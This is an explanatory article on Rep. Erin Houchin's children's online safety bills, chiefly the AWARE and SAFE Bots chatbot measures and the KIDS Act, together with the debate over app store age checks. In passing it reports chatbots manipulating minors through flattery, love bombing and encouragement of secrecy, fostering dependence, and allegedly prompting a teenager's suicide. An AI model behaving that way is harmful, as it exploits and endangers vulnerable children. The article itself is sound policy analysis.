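# Erin Houchin and the House package of children's online safety bills, 2025–2026

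## Houchin, the committee and the bills before it

Erin Houchin is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Indiana's 9th District, in the south of the state. In 2025 and 2026 she wrote or co-led bills on children's online safety, covering AI chatbots, app stores and a minimum age for social media. They were part of a larger effort by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which took up 19 such bills in December 2025 and later combined a dozen measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act). The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026. By then, senators were pursuing a rival bill.

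Houchin spent eight years in the Indiana Senate, where her committees included commerce and technology as well as family and children services, according to the Office of Rep. Erin Houchin. Her office's *Congresswoman Houchin Appointed to Three House Committees in the 118th Congress* (2023) lists her committees for her first term in Congress, in 2023 and 2024, as Financial Services, Rules, and Education and the Workforce. She joined Energy and Commerce only for the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, and also sits on Rules, Budget, and Education and Workforce. She won a third term in November 2026.

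Houchin sits on Energy and Commerce's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which held both of the December 2025 sessions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Resolution* (2025) gives the subcommittee jurisdiction over consumer protection, consumer privacy, product liability and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. This helps explain why many of the bills treat a social media app or a chatbot as a consumer product and rely on the FTC to study it, publish advice about it or enforce rules on it. The resolution also gives Republicans 14 seats on the subcommittee and Democrats 11.

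Houchin also co-chairs the Kids Online Safety Caucus with Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat and her partner on several of the bills. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest; it can draw attention to a bill but cannot amend or advance one. At the launch, Houchin said the group's goal was to "empower parents and protect kids", according to WIBC, an Indianapolis radio station. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a $17 billion settlement in August 2026, the co-chairs welcomed it but said it did not replace action by Congress (Office of Rep. Erin Houchin, *House Kids Online Safety Caucus Co-chairs Statement on Historic $17 Billion Meta*, 2026).

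### How a bill moves, and when it lapses

After a member introduces a bill, the House sends it to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills go no further. The committee's chair chooses which bills get a hearing, where invited witnesses describe their strengths and weaknesses, and which get a markup, where members propose amendments and vote. A subcommittee can hold hearings and markups first, but only the full committee can report a bill to the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A bill that a subcommittee approves therefore still needs a vote in the full committee, which it may never get.

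The House usually considers a bill in one of two ways. Under "suspension of the rules", members debate for at most 40 minutes, cannot offer amendments, and need a two-thirds majority to pass the bill. Otherwise the Rules Committee, on which Houchin sits, writes a special rule setting the terms of debate, and the bill needs only a simple majority. Nine of the committee's 13 members come from the majority party, and it generally acts for that party's leaders.

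Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Senators can take up a bill at once only if nobody objects. Otherwise the process takes several days and in practice needs three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 votes. Both chambers must then agree to identical text before the president can sign it. A party can pass a bill through a House committee, and often through the full House, on its own votes, but it rarely has enough votes to do the same in the Senate. A Democratic co-sponsor such as Auchincloss is therefore useful to a Republican author, even in a House with a Republican majority.

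The bills also face a deadline. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not become law by then must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Parry and Castro (2026) reported in *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses* that Democrats won control of the House in the November 2026 midterm elections. Since the majority party supplies every committee chair, a Democrat will decide from January which online safety bills Energy and Commerce considers.

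### Four terms in the debate

Much of the disagreement over the bills concerns four legal ideas.

Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. If a state banned the sale of energy drinks to anyone under 16, and Congress then passed a preemptive law setting the minimum age at 12, a shop in that state could sell them to a 13-year-old.

A duty of care is a legal obligation on a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to its users. For example, a shopkeeper with a wet floor has to mop it or put up a sign, and if he does neither, he may have to pay a customer who slips.

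The knowledge standard sets what a company must know about a user's age before its obligations to minors apply. A narrow standard would cover only companies that actually knew a user was a minor, while a broader one would also cover companies that ignored clear signs that the user was a minor.

Age verification means checking that a person is as old as they claim to be, for instance with a government ID or a face scan.

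### The attempt of 2024

The previous Congress came close to passing a law but failed, so the committee started again in 2025. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that combined the Kids Online Safety Act (the Senate KOSA) with an update of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The Senate KOSA, led by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put a duty of care on online platforms. COPPA, a 1998 law, limits what websites may collect from children under 13. The update, known as COPPA 2.0, would extend protection to teenagers.

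In September 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Houchin had not yet joined the committee, so she had no vote. House leaders never brought the bill to the floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Feiner writes in *House energy commerce kids online safety package hearing* that the House was where the leading bill "came to die".

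The lopsided Senate vote can suggest more agreement than existed. Senators of both parties supported a duty of care, but House Republicans left it out of the version they wrote in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *House Offers Pared-Back Kids Online Safety Bill* (2025) noted on the morning of the first hearing.

### The hearing of 2 December 2025

The committee's Republican leaders began with many small bills instead of one large one. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the full committee, and Gus Bilirakis of Florida, chairman of the subcommittee, put 19 bills on the agenda for a hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Legislative Hearing on Protections for Children*, 2025). Six did not yet have a bill number, and three of those six were Houchin's. Bilirakis told the hearing that the bills were "not stand-alone solutions" and would reinforce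 one another. The aim was to adjust them until a package had enough support to pass the House, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Apart from Houchin's RESET Act, which the subcommittee dropped before its next session, the bills fall into five kinds.

Five of the bills call for studies and guidance and place few requirements on companies. The Safe Social Media Act directs the FTC to study, with the Department of Health and Human Services, how long teenagers spend on social media, what data platforms collect, how companies use or share it, and what harms follow. The Promoting a Safe Internet for Minors Act requires a national education campaign. The No Fentanyl on Social Media Act calls for a report on how minors find the drug online. The Assessing Safety Tools for Parents and Minors Act has the FTC review the industry's own safety efforts, and the Kids Internet Safety Partnership Act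 brings agencies and outside groups together to draw up good practice.

Six more put duties on platforms. The broadest is the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (the House KOSA), which Bilirakis sponsored. The others each address a narrower problem:

- Sammy's Law would make large social media platforms open children's accounts to outside safety software that a parent chooses.
- The SCREEN Act would require age verification on pornography sites.
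- The Safe Messaging for Kids Act deals with disappearing messages and direct contact with minors.
- The Safer GAMING Act covers communication between players in online games.
- The Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act would let users turn off recommendations that draw on their personal data.

Three bills concern privacy. COPPA 2.0 returned in a House version. The SPY Kids Act would restrict market research on minors, and the Don't Sell Kids' Data Act would stop data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling minors' information. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, proposed the last of these.

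Two bills deal with app stores: the App Store Accountability Act, from John James, a Michigan Republican, and the Parents Over Platforms Act, from Auchincloss and Houchin. Houchin led the remaining two bills, which were the only proposals on AI chatbots before the committee.

| Houchin's bill | Number | Democratic partner | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWARE Act | H.R. 5360 | Jake Auchincloss | Have the FTC publish guidance on minors' use of AI chatbots |
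| SAFE Bots Act | H.R. 6489 | Jake Auchincloss | Set rules for chatbots that talk with minors |
| Parents Over Platforms Act | H.R. 6333 | Jake Auchincloss (lead sponsor) | Divide age checks between app stores and app developers |
| RESET Act, later the GUARDIAN Act | H.R. 6488 | None at the hearing | Originally, keep under-16s off social media |

The committee listed Auchincloss beside Houchin on the SAFE Bots Act for the hearing, but named her alone nine days later. The Office of Rep. Erin Houchin's *Houchin Applauds Subcommittee Passage of Three Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2025) still called the bill bipartisan. Her office's *Houchin Highlights Legislative Push to Protect Children Online* (2025) presented the RESET Act as a bill about safer default settings, limits on addictive content and parental oversight, and did not mention a ban. But the original text included a full social media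 ban for under-16s, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

Houchin said all four bills shared the goal of "putting families back in control". Critics at the hearing thought the whole agenda was too weak. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the Republican legislation "does not do the job", and youth safety advocates agreed, as Bloomberg Government's *Youth Online Safety Bills Face Industry and Advocacy Opposition* (2025) reported. Technology companies called the bills well-intentioned but flawed.

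### The markup of 11 December

Nine days after the hearing, the subcommittee met again to amend and vote on the bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce CMT Subcommittee Markup of Online Safety Bills* (2025) lists 18 bills, all of which had bill numbers by then. The subcommittee sent all 18 to the full committee, including three of Houchin's, but the votes on the House KOSA and COPPA 2.0 were along party lines.

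Guthrie told members that the bills had three themes: safe settings by default, privacy protection for teenagers, and tools for parents. Democrats objected to the third theme and to the preemption language in several bills. Pallone argued that some of the proposals put the burden on overstretched parents when companies should be making safer products, and that teenagers in neglectful or abusive homes could be harmed if a parent had complete access to their online lives. He also warned that age checks could give companies even more sensitive data, such as government IDs. His objections apply particularly to Houchin's approach, because she presented parental control as the common theme of her bills. But Pallone also praised the bipartisan work on many of the bills and pointed out that two more, the SPY Kids Act and the Safer GAMING Act, had gained Democratic support since the hearing.

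Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected more broadly that she saw nothing on the list about platform design, comprehensive privacy or competition, and she told colleagues not to mistake the number of bills for progress. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, was also angry that competition had been left out. She wanted a vote on her App Store Freedom Act, which she said would protect children by opening the app market to more rivals, and she blamed "the pressure of Big Tech" for its exclusion. Trahan added that Apple's lobbyists had been on Capitol Hill the day before. Guthrie replied that the bill was mainly about competition, not child safety, according to Hendrix (2025) in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. The accusation about Big Tech's influence remains unproven. A lobbying visit is weak evidence of why a chairman left a bill out, and Guthrie's reason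 is plausible on its face.

Democrats also doubted whether the FTC could carry out its duties under the bills. Pallone said that President Trump had made children less safe online by trying to fire the agency's Democratic commissioners, and Yvette Clarke of New York called for a fully staffed commission. The FTC's capacity matters most for bills that consist largely of instructions to the agency, such as Houchin's AWARE Act. That bill would place no new rules on chatbot companies, and its value to parents would depend on the quality of the agency's advice.

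## Houchin's proposals on AI chatbots and minors

Houchin argues that chatbots pose a danger that social media feeds do not, because children form emotional attachments to them. She told the subcommittee on 11 December 2025 that many minors do not realize they are talking to software. A chatbot can sound authoritative, answer at any hour and appear to offer medical advice, with no guarantee that it will direct a child in crisis to real help. In the transcript published by Hendrix, she calls parents "quite simply outmatched". Two weeks earlier, she said on a webcast that "no chatbot should act like a therapist or a doctor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Panel Weighs New Guardrails for AI Chatbots* (2025).

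Houchin does not want to keep children away from chatbots altogether. In September 2025 she said that AI can offer "real opportunities for learning and connection", but that parents need tools to make sure children use it safely and at a suitable age (Ripon Advance, *Houchin sponsors bipartisan AWARE Act to educate public on AI chatbots*). At the markup she said the SAFE Bots Act would protect both innovation and children. Her two chatbot bills are accordingly much milder than her original social media bill, and neither would stop a child from using a chatbot.

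Other speakers on the webcast supported parts of her case. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, said that young people often think human-like technologies are alive and trust too much of what they learn from them. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, said that three in four teenagers use some form of AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Fazlullah also said that about 30 percent like talking to AI at least as much as talking to people, and that only about 37 percent of parents know their teenagers use AI. These figures support Houchin's points about attachment and about parents, but give less support to her point that children mistake software for a person, since a teenager who prefers AI to people presumably knows the difference.

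### The AWARE Act

Houchin introduced the AWARE Act on 15 September 2025 with Auchincloss, who said that internal Facebook documents had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with 12-year-olds. The bill gave the FTC 180 days after enactment to publish guidance for parents, teachers and minors. According to the sponsors' summary, reported by Ripon Advance, the guidance would cover how to identify unsafe bots, how chatbots collect data, and how families can supervise their use.

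The version in the KIDS Act is looser. It gives the FTC a year to produce material on "the risks and benefits of chatbot use," whereas the summary referred to unsafe bots. The difference could matter to a parent choosing between two apps, because guidance on spotting unsafe chatbots would have to describe what makes one unsafe, but a general account of risks and benefits might not. The FTC would also have to model the guidance on Youville, one of its existing programs, in a way that suits minors.

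Guidance costs little and is hard to object to, but it reaches only the people who look for it. If Fazlullah's figure is right, most parents of teenagers who use AI do not know that their children use it, so they have little reason to look for a government guide to chatbots. Schools may be the better route, since the bill also covers material for teachers.

### The SAFE Bots Act

The SAFE Bots Act would put duties on companies. Its first public text was a discussion draft of 21 November 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safeguarding Adolescents From Exploitative BOTs Act* (2025). The bill Houchin introduced in the House on 5 December opens with the same provisions.

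The draft defines a chatbot as an AI system, sold or offered to consumers, that converses in ordinary language and responds to what the user has said. This covers general assistants as well as companions. A company is exempt if its chat function is only incidental to the main purpose of its website or app, as with a shoe shop's customer service bot. It is less clear whether the exemption covers AI characters inside a social media app, because the company could argue that people mainly use the app to share posts. The Facebook chatbots that Auchincloss complained about might be exempt for this reason.

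The draft defines a minor as anyone under 17, and its duties apply only to users the company knows are minors. A company "knows" if it has actual knowledge or would have known but for its own willful disregard. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that willful disregard is hard to prove. A court would probably want evidence that the company thought a user was very likely a minor and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The draft also says that companies need not collect age information they do not already collect.

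For users it knows to be minors, a company would have four main duties:

- It could not offer a chatbot that tells a minor it is a licensed professional, unless that is true.
- It would have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system, at the start of the first interaction and whenever the minor asks.
- It would have to give details of a crisis hotline when the minor brings up suicide or suicidal thoughts.
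- It would need reasonable policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use, and to "address" sexual material, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

Houchin's descriptions of these duties go further than the bill's wording. She told the subcommittee that minors would learn that a chatbot cannot give licensed professional advice, but the disclosure clause does not require this. She also said that hotline information would appear when a minor raises self-harm, and the Office of Rep. Erin Houchin's *Houchin Bills to Protect Children from AI Dangers* (2026) repeats this, but the clause mentions only suicide and suicidal ideation. Her office adds that companies would need policies to "prevent" minors from reaching sexual content, but the bill requires policies to "address" it, which is a vaguer duty.

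The National Institutes of Health (NIH) would run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, following the same young people over time. It would examine both benefits and risks, including effects on loneliness, anxiety, social skills, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The NIH's report would be due within four years of enactment, which leaves no time to set up a four-year study or analyze its results. Companies' duties would begin after one year, so the warnings would be in use long before the findings were available. The bill also doesn't require the study to test whether disclosures and break prompts change what young people do, which is the main thing Congress would need to know before keeping or strengthening them.

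The FTC would enforce the companies' duties as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could seek civil penalties. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents for damages or a court order to stop a violation, but not while a federal case over the same violation was under way. The draft gives families no right to sue. It would have blocked any state law that "covers a matter described in" the companies' duties, even a stricter one.

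### From the December markup to the KIDS Act

The subcommittee spent little time on either bill. No member spoke on the AWARE Act. Bilirakis offered a replacement text, and members approved the text and then the bill by voice vote. Houchin was the only member to speak on the SAFE Bots Act. Nobody offered an amendment, and the bill also passed by voice vote. During debate on a different bill, Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, spoke of a 14-year-old boy from Orlando who had died by suicide. Soto said a chatbot had prompted the boy to take his life.

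Houchin had been negotiating with Democrats over the previous few days, which may explain why none of them spoke against her bill. She promised four changes before the full committee took it up:

- clearer definitions
- content rules that would not catch legitimate or informational discussion
- a "more reasonable timeframe" for break prompts
- preemption language that would preserve state consumer protection law and common law claims, such as negligence suits

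In March 2026 the full committee folded both bills into the KIDS Act. Guthrie put forward the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026). He and Pallone then agreed on a further revision and released it on 22 June, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the version that the House passed a week later.

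| Provision | Draft, November 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company "knows" a user is a minor | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Knew or should have known |
| Sexual content that policies must address | Sexual material harmful to minors | Any access to sexual material harmful to minors | Sexual exploitation and abuse |
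| Gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol | Covers the subjects broadly | Covers only their promotion | Covers only their promotion |
| Break prompt | After three hours | After three hours | After three hours |
| State laws | Blocks any law on the same matters | Blocks only laws that conflict | Blocks only laws that conflict; keeps stronger protections |

Houchin kept her promise on informational content. Since March the bill has covered only the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol, and it does not require companies to stop minors from finding information on how to prevent those harms. A chatbot could still help a student with an essay on addiction. She also kept her promise on state law, and the June text went further than she had proposed. The definitions changed only slightly. For example, a chatbot provider was redefined as someone "engaged in the business of" providing one.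 The break prompt stayed at three hours.

The most important change for companies, which was not on her list, is that under the June text a company has duties to a user if it should have known that the user was a minor. It could no longer escape those duties by failing to notice obvious signs of a user's age. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned, which is much easier to prove than willful disregard.

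The provision on sexual content became less helpful. The November and March texts defined "sexual material harmful to minors" as pictures, film and other visual depictions, which left out written conversation. The June text replaced this with a list of federal crimes, including the enticement of minors, child pornography and sex trafficking, which removes ordinary pornography from the chatbot rules. It is also unclear how crimes written for human offenders would apply to romantic or sexual messages that a chatbot generates. None of the three versions clearly covers the "sensual" conversations that Auchincloss had cited as a reason to act.

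### A worked example

Suppose a 14-year-old girl opens a companion app account with a false birth year. She talks to the chatbot every evening, sometimes for hours, and one night writes that she has been hurting herself. The June text would apply as follows.

The chatbot rules don't require an app to check a user's age at sign-up. If the company has no sign that the user is a minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything at first. If the user later mentions her ninth-grade teacher, a court would have to decide whether a reasonably diligent company would have noticed that she was a minor. If so, she becomes a covered user, and the chatbot must tell her that it is an AI system if she asks, but it doesn't have to repeat the reminder every evening.

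Under Houchin's proposals, a chatbot could not tell a minor that it is a licensed therapist, but it could still discuss the minor's problems as a therapist would. It could also say that it misses the minor, or urge them to stay when they try to leave.

The bill would have chatbots advise minors to take a break after three uninterrupted hours of use, though minors could ignore the advice. The bill does not define an interruption, so a pause for dinner might restart the three-hour count.

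If a minor tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself, the company may have no duty to respond. The chatbot must give her the hotline details only if she mentions suicide or suicidal ideation, and many people who injure themselves are not suicidal. Even then, it does not have to end the conversation, alert a human or tell her parents. The policies that companies must adopt do not cover self-harm, so the chatbot rules contain no direct ban on encouraging it.

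The AWARE Act would have its effect before a minor talks to a chatbot, if her parents or a teacher had read the FTC's guide and discussed chatbots with her. It would change nothing during the conversation.

If the girl were seriously harmed, the FTC or a state attorney general could act against the company, but only for breaking one of these rules. Her parents would have to rely on state law, for instance by suing over a defective product. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June text expressly preserves such claims, which may help the family more than any of the warnings.

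### The case that the bills are too weak

The example shows why critics want rules on how companies design chatbots. On the November webcast, Fazlullah said that AI companions use techniques similar to those of child predators, including flattery, "love bombing" and "encouraging secrecy and isolation". Radesky was concerned about systems designed to keep users engaged. The SAFE Bots Act restricts none of these practices, so a company could comply fully and still design a chatbot to make a child dependent on it.

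At the December markup, Trahan attacked the list of bills for combining weak standards with limits on what states could do. The June text largely addresses her objection about the states, since it would let them pass stronger protections for minors. Her objection about weak standards still applies. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

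Houchin's best defense is that she never presented the bill as a complete solution. She told the subcommittee that it would create "clear baseline guardrails". This is a reasonable defense of a first federal law, particularly one that lets states do more, but it does little to justify the gap on self-harm. That gap leaves the bill short of her own description, and Congress could close it by adding a few words.

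### The case that they go too far

Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, said on the same webcast that society repeatedly overreacts to technologies that children take up. "Don't freak out", he said, comparing concern about chatbots to earlier panics over video games and social media. But he accepted that companies should fix real faults, such as safeguards that break down during long conversations. This weakens his case against Houchin's bill in particular, since a break prompt is a mild response to that fault.

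Ambrose (2026) makes a more detailed argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose favors transparency, help for parents and narrow safeguards against documented harms, and opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Most of Houchin's proposals are measures of the kind Ambrose favors. The sharper disagreement is over state regulation. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children. The November draft would have prevented much of that patchwork, but the June text would allow it. Houchin told the subcommittee that she wanted both regulatory certainty for companies and room for state consumer protection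 law, and the final House text gives much more weight to state law.

The bills could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may apply a lenient test when a law makes a company give purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own product. A statement that a chatbot is an AI system seems to qualify for that test, but hotline details qualify less clearly because they are not information about the product. The policies on gambling and drugs could face a stricter test because they single out particular subjects. The KIDS Act that reached the U.S. Congress in March would have allowed challenges to the law as a whole only within 90 days of enactment and only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

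### Stricter bills in the Senate

Senators have proposed rules that go well beyond Houchin's. The CHATBOT Act comes from Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), with John Curtis (R-Utah) and Adam Schiff (D-California). According to the committee's summary, children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "Family Account" with parent-controlled settings, and no minor could open an account without a parent's verified consent. Teenagers could join a Family Account or use their own, with the safeguards fixed at the strictest level. The safeguards include limits on time and on the chatbot's memory, because long conversations make unsafe behavior more likely. The bill would also ban the use of minors' data for targeted advertising.

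Under this bill, the 14-year-old in the example would need a parent's consent before her first conversation, and she would face a time limit, whereas Houchin's bill offers only advice. She could not seek help from a chatbot without a parent knowing that she had an account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that the bill assumes one arrangement suits everyone. Pallone's warning about teenagers in abusive homes applies more strongly to this bill than to the SAFE Bots Act, which gives parents no access to a child's conversations.

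Curtis and Schiff unveiled their own bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, on 23 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), one day after Guthrie and Pallone released their revised text. It comes closest to what critics of Houchin's approach want. According to the Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, the bill would require companies to assess and reduce risks to children before launching a chatbot, before each major update and every year. Independent auditors would check their work annually. The bill would also bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and from engaging in sexually explicit interactions with children. Companies would have to notify a parent if a child faced an imminent risk of serious harm.

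This bill would fill most of the gaps in the example, including the one on self-harm. It would also make companies estimate users' ages and treat anyone unverified as a child. The girl could no longer pass as an adult by giving a false birth year, but adults would have to prove their age to use a chatbot without the restrictions for children. Houchin's bill avoids that burden by requiring companies to act only on what they know or should know about a user's age, so it would miss some children.

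In July 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a narrower bill that covers only companion chatbots. It would require parental safeguards and ban the chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill would more directly address the kind of conversation Auchincloss described than any version of the SAFE Bots Act would.

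After the House passed the KIDS Act, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, Law360 reported. In October 2026, the two chambers had still not reconciled their competing bills, according to Roll Call.

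## Who should check a child's age, and whether to set a minimum age

The chatbot rules protect only users whom a company knows, or should know, to be minors. Many of the committee's other bills have the same limit, so whether a child is protected depends partly on who finds out the child's age and how. Houchin's app store bill with Auchincloss would let phones pass a child's age range to apps. Her social media bills would either keep children under 16 off the platforms or require a parent's consent first.

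### The case for checking at the app store

John James argues that an app store should follow the same rules as a corner shop, which cannot knowingly sell adult or addictive products to minors. His App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads anything. Parents would deal with one company instead of dozens, and would decide whether to allow an app before their child opened it. James told the subcommittee on 11 December 2025 that 88 percent of parents want app stores to require their approval, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, also urged Congress to pass the bill.

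Utah became the first state to enact such a law in March 2025. Meta, X and Snap praised it, saying that parents want a "one-stop shop" for age checks (Axios, 2025). The platforms have an obvious interest in this approach, because it leaves the checking to Apple and Google. They also argue that making each site and app verify ages would be impractical and vastly expand data collection (Lima-Strong, 2026, *House GOP Moves Ahead with Kids Online Safety Package as Democrats Balk*). That argument has some force despite their interest, since one check leaves fewer copies of sensitive data than many.

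In March 2026, James offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026). It would require the store to verify each new user's age group with a method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", and to do the same for existing accounts within 18 months. The store would have to link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download and in-app purchase. The store would not have to require a government ID, and a parent whose age it had verified could state the child's age.

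The bill also treats an app developer who receives the store's age signal as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age group. This is the best answer to the complaint that the bill does nothing after an app is downloaded. A social media company could no longer claim it mistook a 14-year-old for an adult, so any other law protecting known minors would apply.

### The case for sharing the job

Auchincloss and Houchin think developers should have duties of their own. Houchin told the subcommittee that 70 percent of parents want protections that continue after the download. *PPI Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Kids’ Online Safety* (Mortimer, 2026) gives the same figure from polling by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Auchincloss and Houchin's bill. The figure is compatible with James's 88 percent, because a parent can want both.

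Under the Parents Over Platforms Act, as Auchincloss (2026) describes it in *Families deserve a fair shot at protecting children online*, a parent sets up the child's app store account and chooses an age range once, and apps that treat adults and children differently must then respect that range. He argues that James's bill would wear parents down with requests until they approved everything without reading it. This "consent fatigue" is a serious objection to a rule that applies equally to a calculator and a social network. But he overstates the number of requests when he says families would have to identify themselves each time an app updates. The bill's March text requires fresh consent only after a "significant change", such as a new age rating.

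The U.S. House of Representatives' *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025) is less strict about age than its sponsors suggest. A store would have to ask users to declare their age. It "may" try to confirm the answer but would not have to, so a child who sets up a phone alone could claim to be 18. The app could generally rely on the store's age signal, but it could not willfully disregard other information about the child's age.

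The bill is stricter about what happens inside the app. Developers of covered apps would have to make a reasonable effort to keep minors out of adult-only features, and could not show them ads based on their activity on other companies' apps and sites. The same duties would apply to an app's website. The bill also covers game consoles and virtual reality headsets, whereas James's covers phones and tablets.

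### One teenager, two downloads

Suppose a 14-year-old gets a new phone and downloads a weather app, which treats everyone alike, and then a social media app, which has special accounts for teenagers.

| Step | App Store Accountability Act | Parents Over Platforms Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the store account | The store verifies her age group, or a verified parent states it | The store asks for her age and may check it |
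| Weather app: who learns her age group? | The store and the developer | Only the store |
| Weather app: who asks her parent? | The store | Nobody |
| Social media app: who learns her age group? | The store and the developer | The store, and the developer if it uses the store's signal or another method |
| Social media app: who asks her parent? | The store | The developer, but only for material it marks as needing parental guidance or that the law restricts by age |

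Under James's bill, a girl between 13 and 16 who wants to download a weather app and a social media app needs a parent's approval for both, and the weather company learns her age range. Under the Parents Over Platforms Act, the weather company learns nothing about her age, but her parent may not hear about the social media app. The app store must give parents a way to block social media apps, but this helps only parents who use it. The social media app's developer can receive the store's age signal only if the girl or her parent has agreed to share it. Otherwise, the developer must find another way to determine whether she is a minor.

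The Parents Over Platforms Act covers only adults-only apps and apps that offer adults and minors different experiences. So a weather app that tracked all its users and showed them all personalized advertising would apparently escape the bill's ban on showing such advertising to minors.

### Obernolte's objections and Houchin's reply

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who spent 30 years developing apps, voted for both bills at the December markup but found faults in each. He objected that James's bill would make even a weather app collect a child's age group, which he said would bring no benefit and would give criminals more places to find information about minors. James had worked with him on the text, but the March version still required every developer to request the age signal unless the developer barred minors from its app.

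His main objection to the Parents Over Platforms Act was that it would make apps repeat work the app store could do once. An adults-only app would have to run its own age check, and apps would have to obtain their own parental consent. Obernolte warned of a hundred separate collections of data about minors, one for each app on a typical phone.

He was right about consent but exaggerated the number of age checks. Most covered apps could rely on the store's signal. The bill requires a further check only for adults-only apps that the law restricts to adults, and only when the signal identifies the user as an adult. That check makes sense if the signal might be based only on the age a child claims, but it would be unnecessary if stores had to verify ages, as James proposes.

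Obernolte also wanted developers to be allowed to use the age signal to improve an app for children, and he thought limits on data collection belonged in a general privacy law. He asked for a combined bill. Houchin replied that she largely agreed with his suggestions and hoped to work on a "unified solution". If she meant the changes on age checks and consent, she was accepting much of James's approach, and the main remaining difference would be the duties on developers.

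Later in the same debate she went much further, saying that any measure without age verification and a minimum age of 16, at least for the most "egregious apps and algorithms", would not be "getting at the problem". Her own Parents Over Platforms Act requires neither.

She also said that children get around parental controls by using school Chromebooks or friends' devices. This is a problem for any system based on a child's phone, and especially for James's, because a child can open a social media site in a laptop's browser without visiting an app store. The Parents Over Platforms Act covers such websites, but if a child uses a friend's device, the site may receive the friend's age signal.

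### The case for competing app stores

Kat Cammack and Lori Trahan thought both bills relied on the wrong companies. Cammack's App Store Freedom Act would require phone operating systems to allow outside app stores, as Roll Call (2025) reported. She said asking Apple and Google to verify children's ages was like asking a fox to guard a henhouse. Trahan imagined a store that child safety experts would curate, which parents could choose once instead of checking every app. She suggested an organization such as Common Sense Media could run one.

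A store that carries only suitable apps has an advantage over age checks because it doesn't require a child's exact age. But it works only if the child cannot install another store. Guthrie said pornography had been among the first things to appear when Europe opened up app marketplaces. Trahan answered that parents would find it easier to block a whole store than to manage apps one at a time.

Guthrie said he had offered to advance the bill if it opened phones only to app stores for people aged 16 and younger. Cammack replied that some of the suggested changes would have exempted Apple and Google and defeated the bill's purpose. Guthrie said he would not have supported such an exemption. They did not reach an agreement, but Guthrie promised to keep working on the issue.

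Congress would also have to be careful when combining her bill with James's. The March text covers only companies that control both an app store and the operating system it runs on, so an independent store would not have to check ages. The Parents Over Platforms Act has no such exemption.

### Why the KIDS Act contains neither app store bill

By March 2026, months of bipartisan talks had collapsed, according to Mortimer. Guthrie scheduled James's bill for the full committee and left out the Parents Over Platforms Act. He may have preferred James's approach. In December he had said he wanted a law requiring a parent's agreement before anything reached a young child's phone, which is close to what James proposes.

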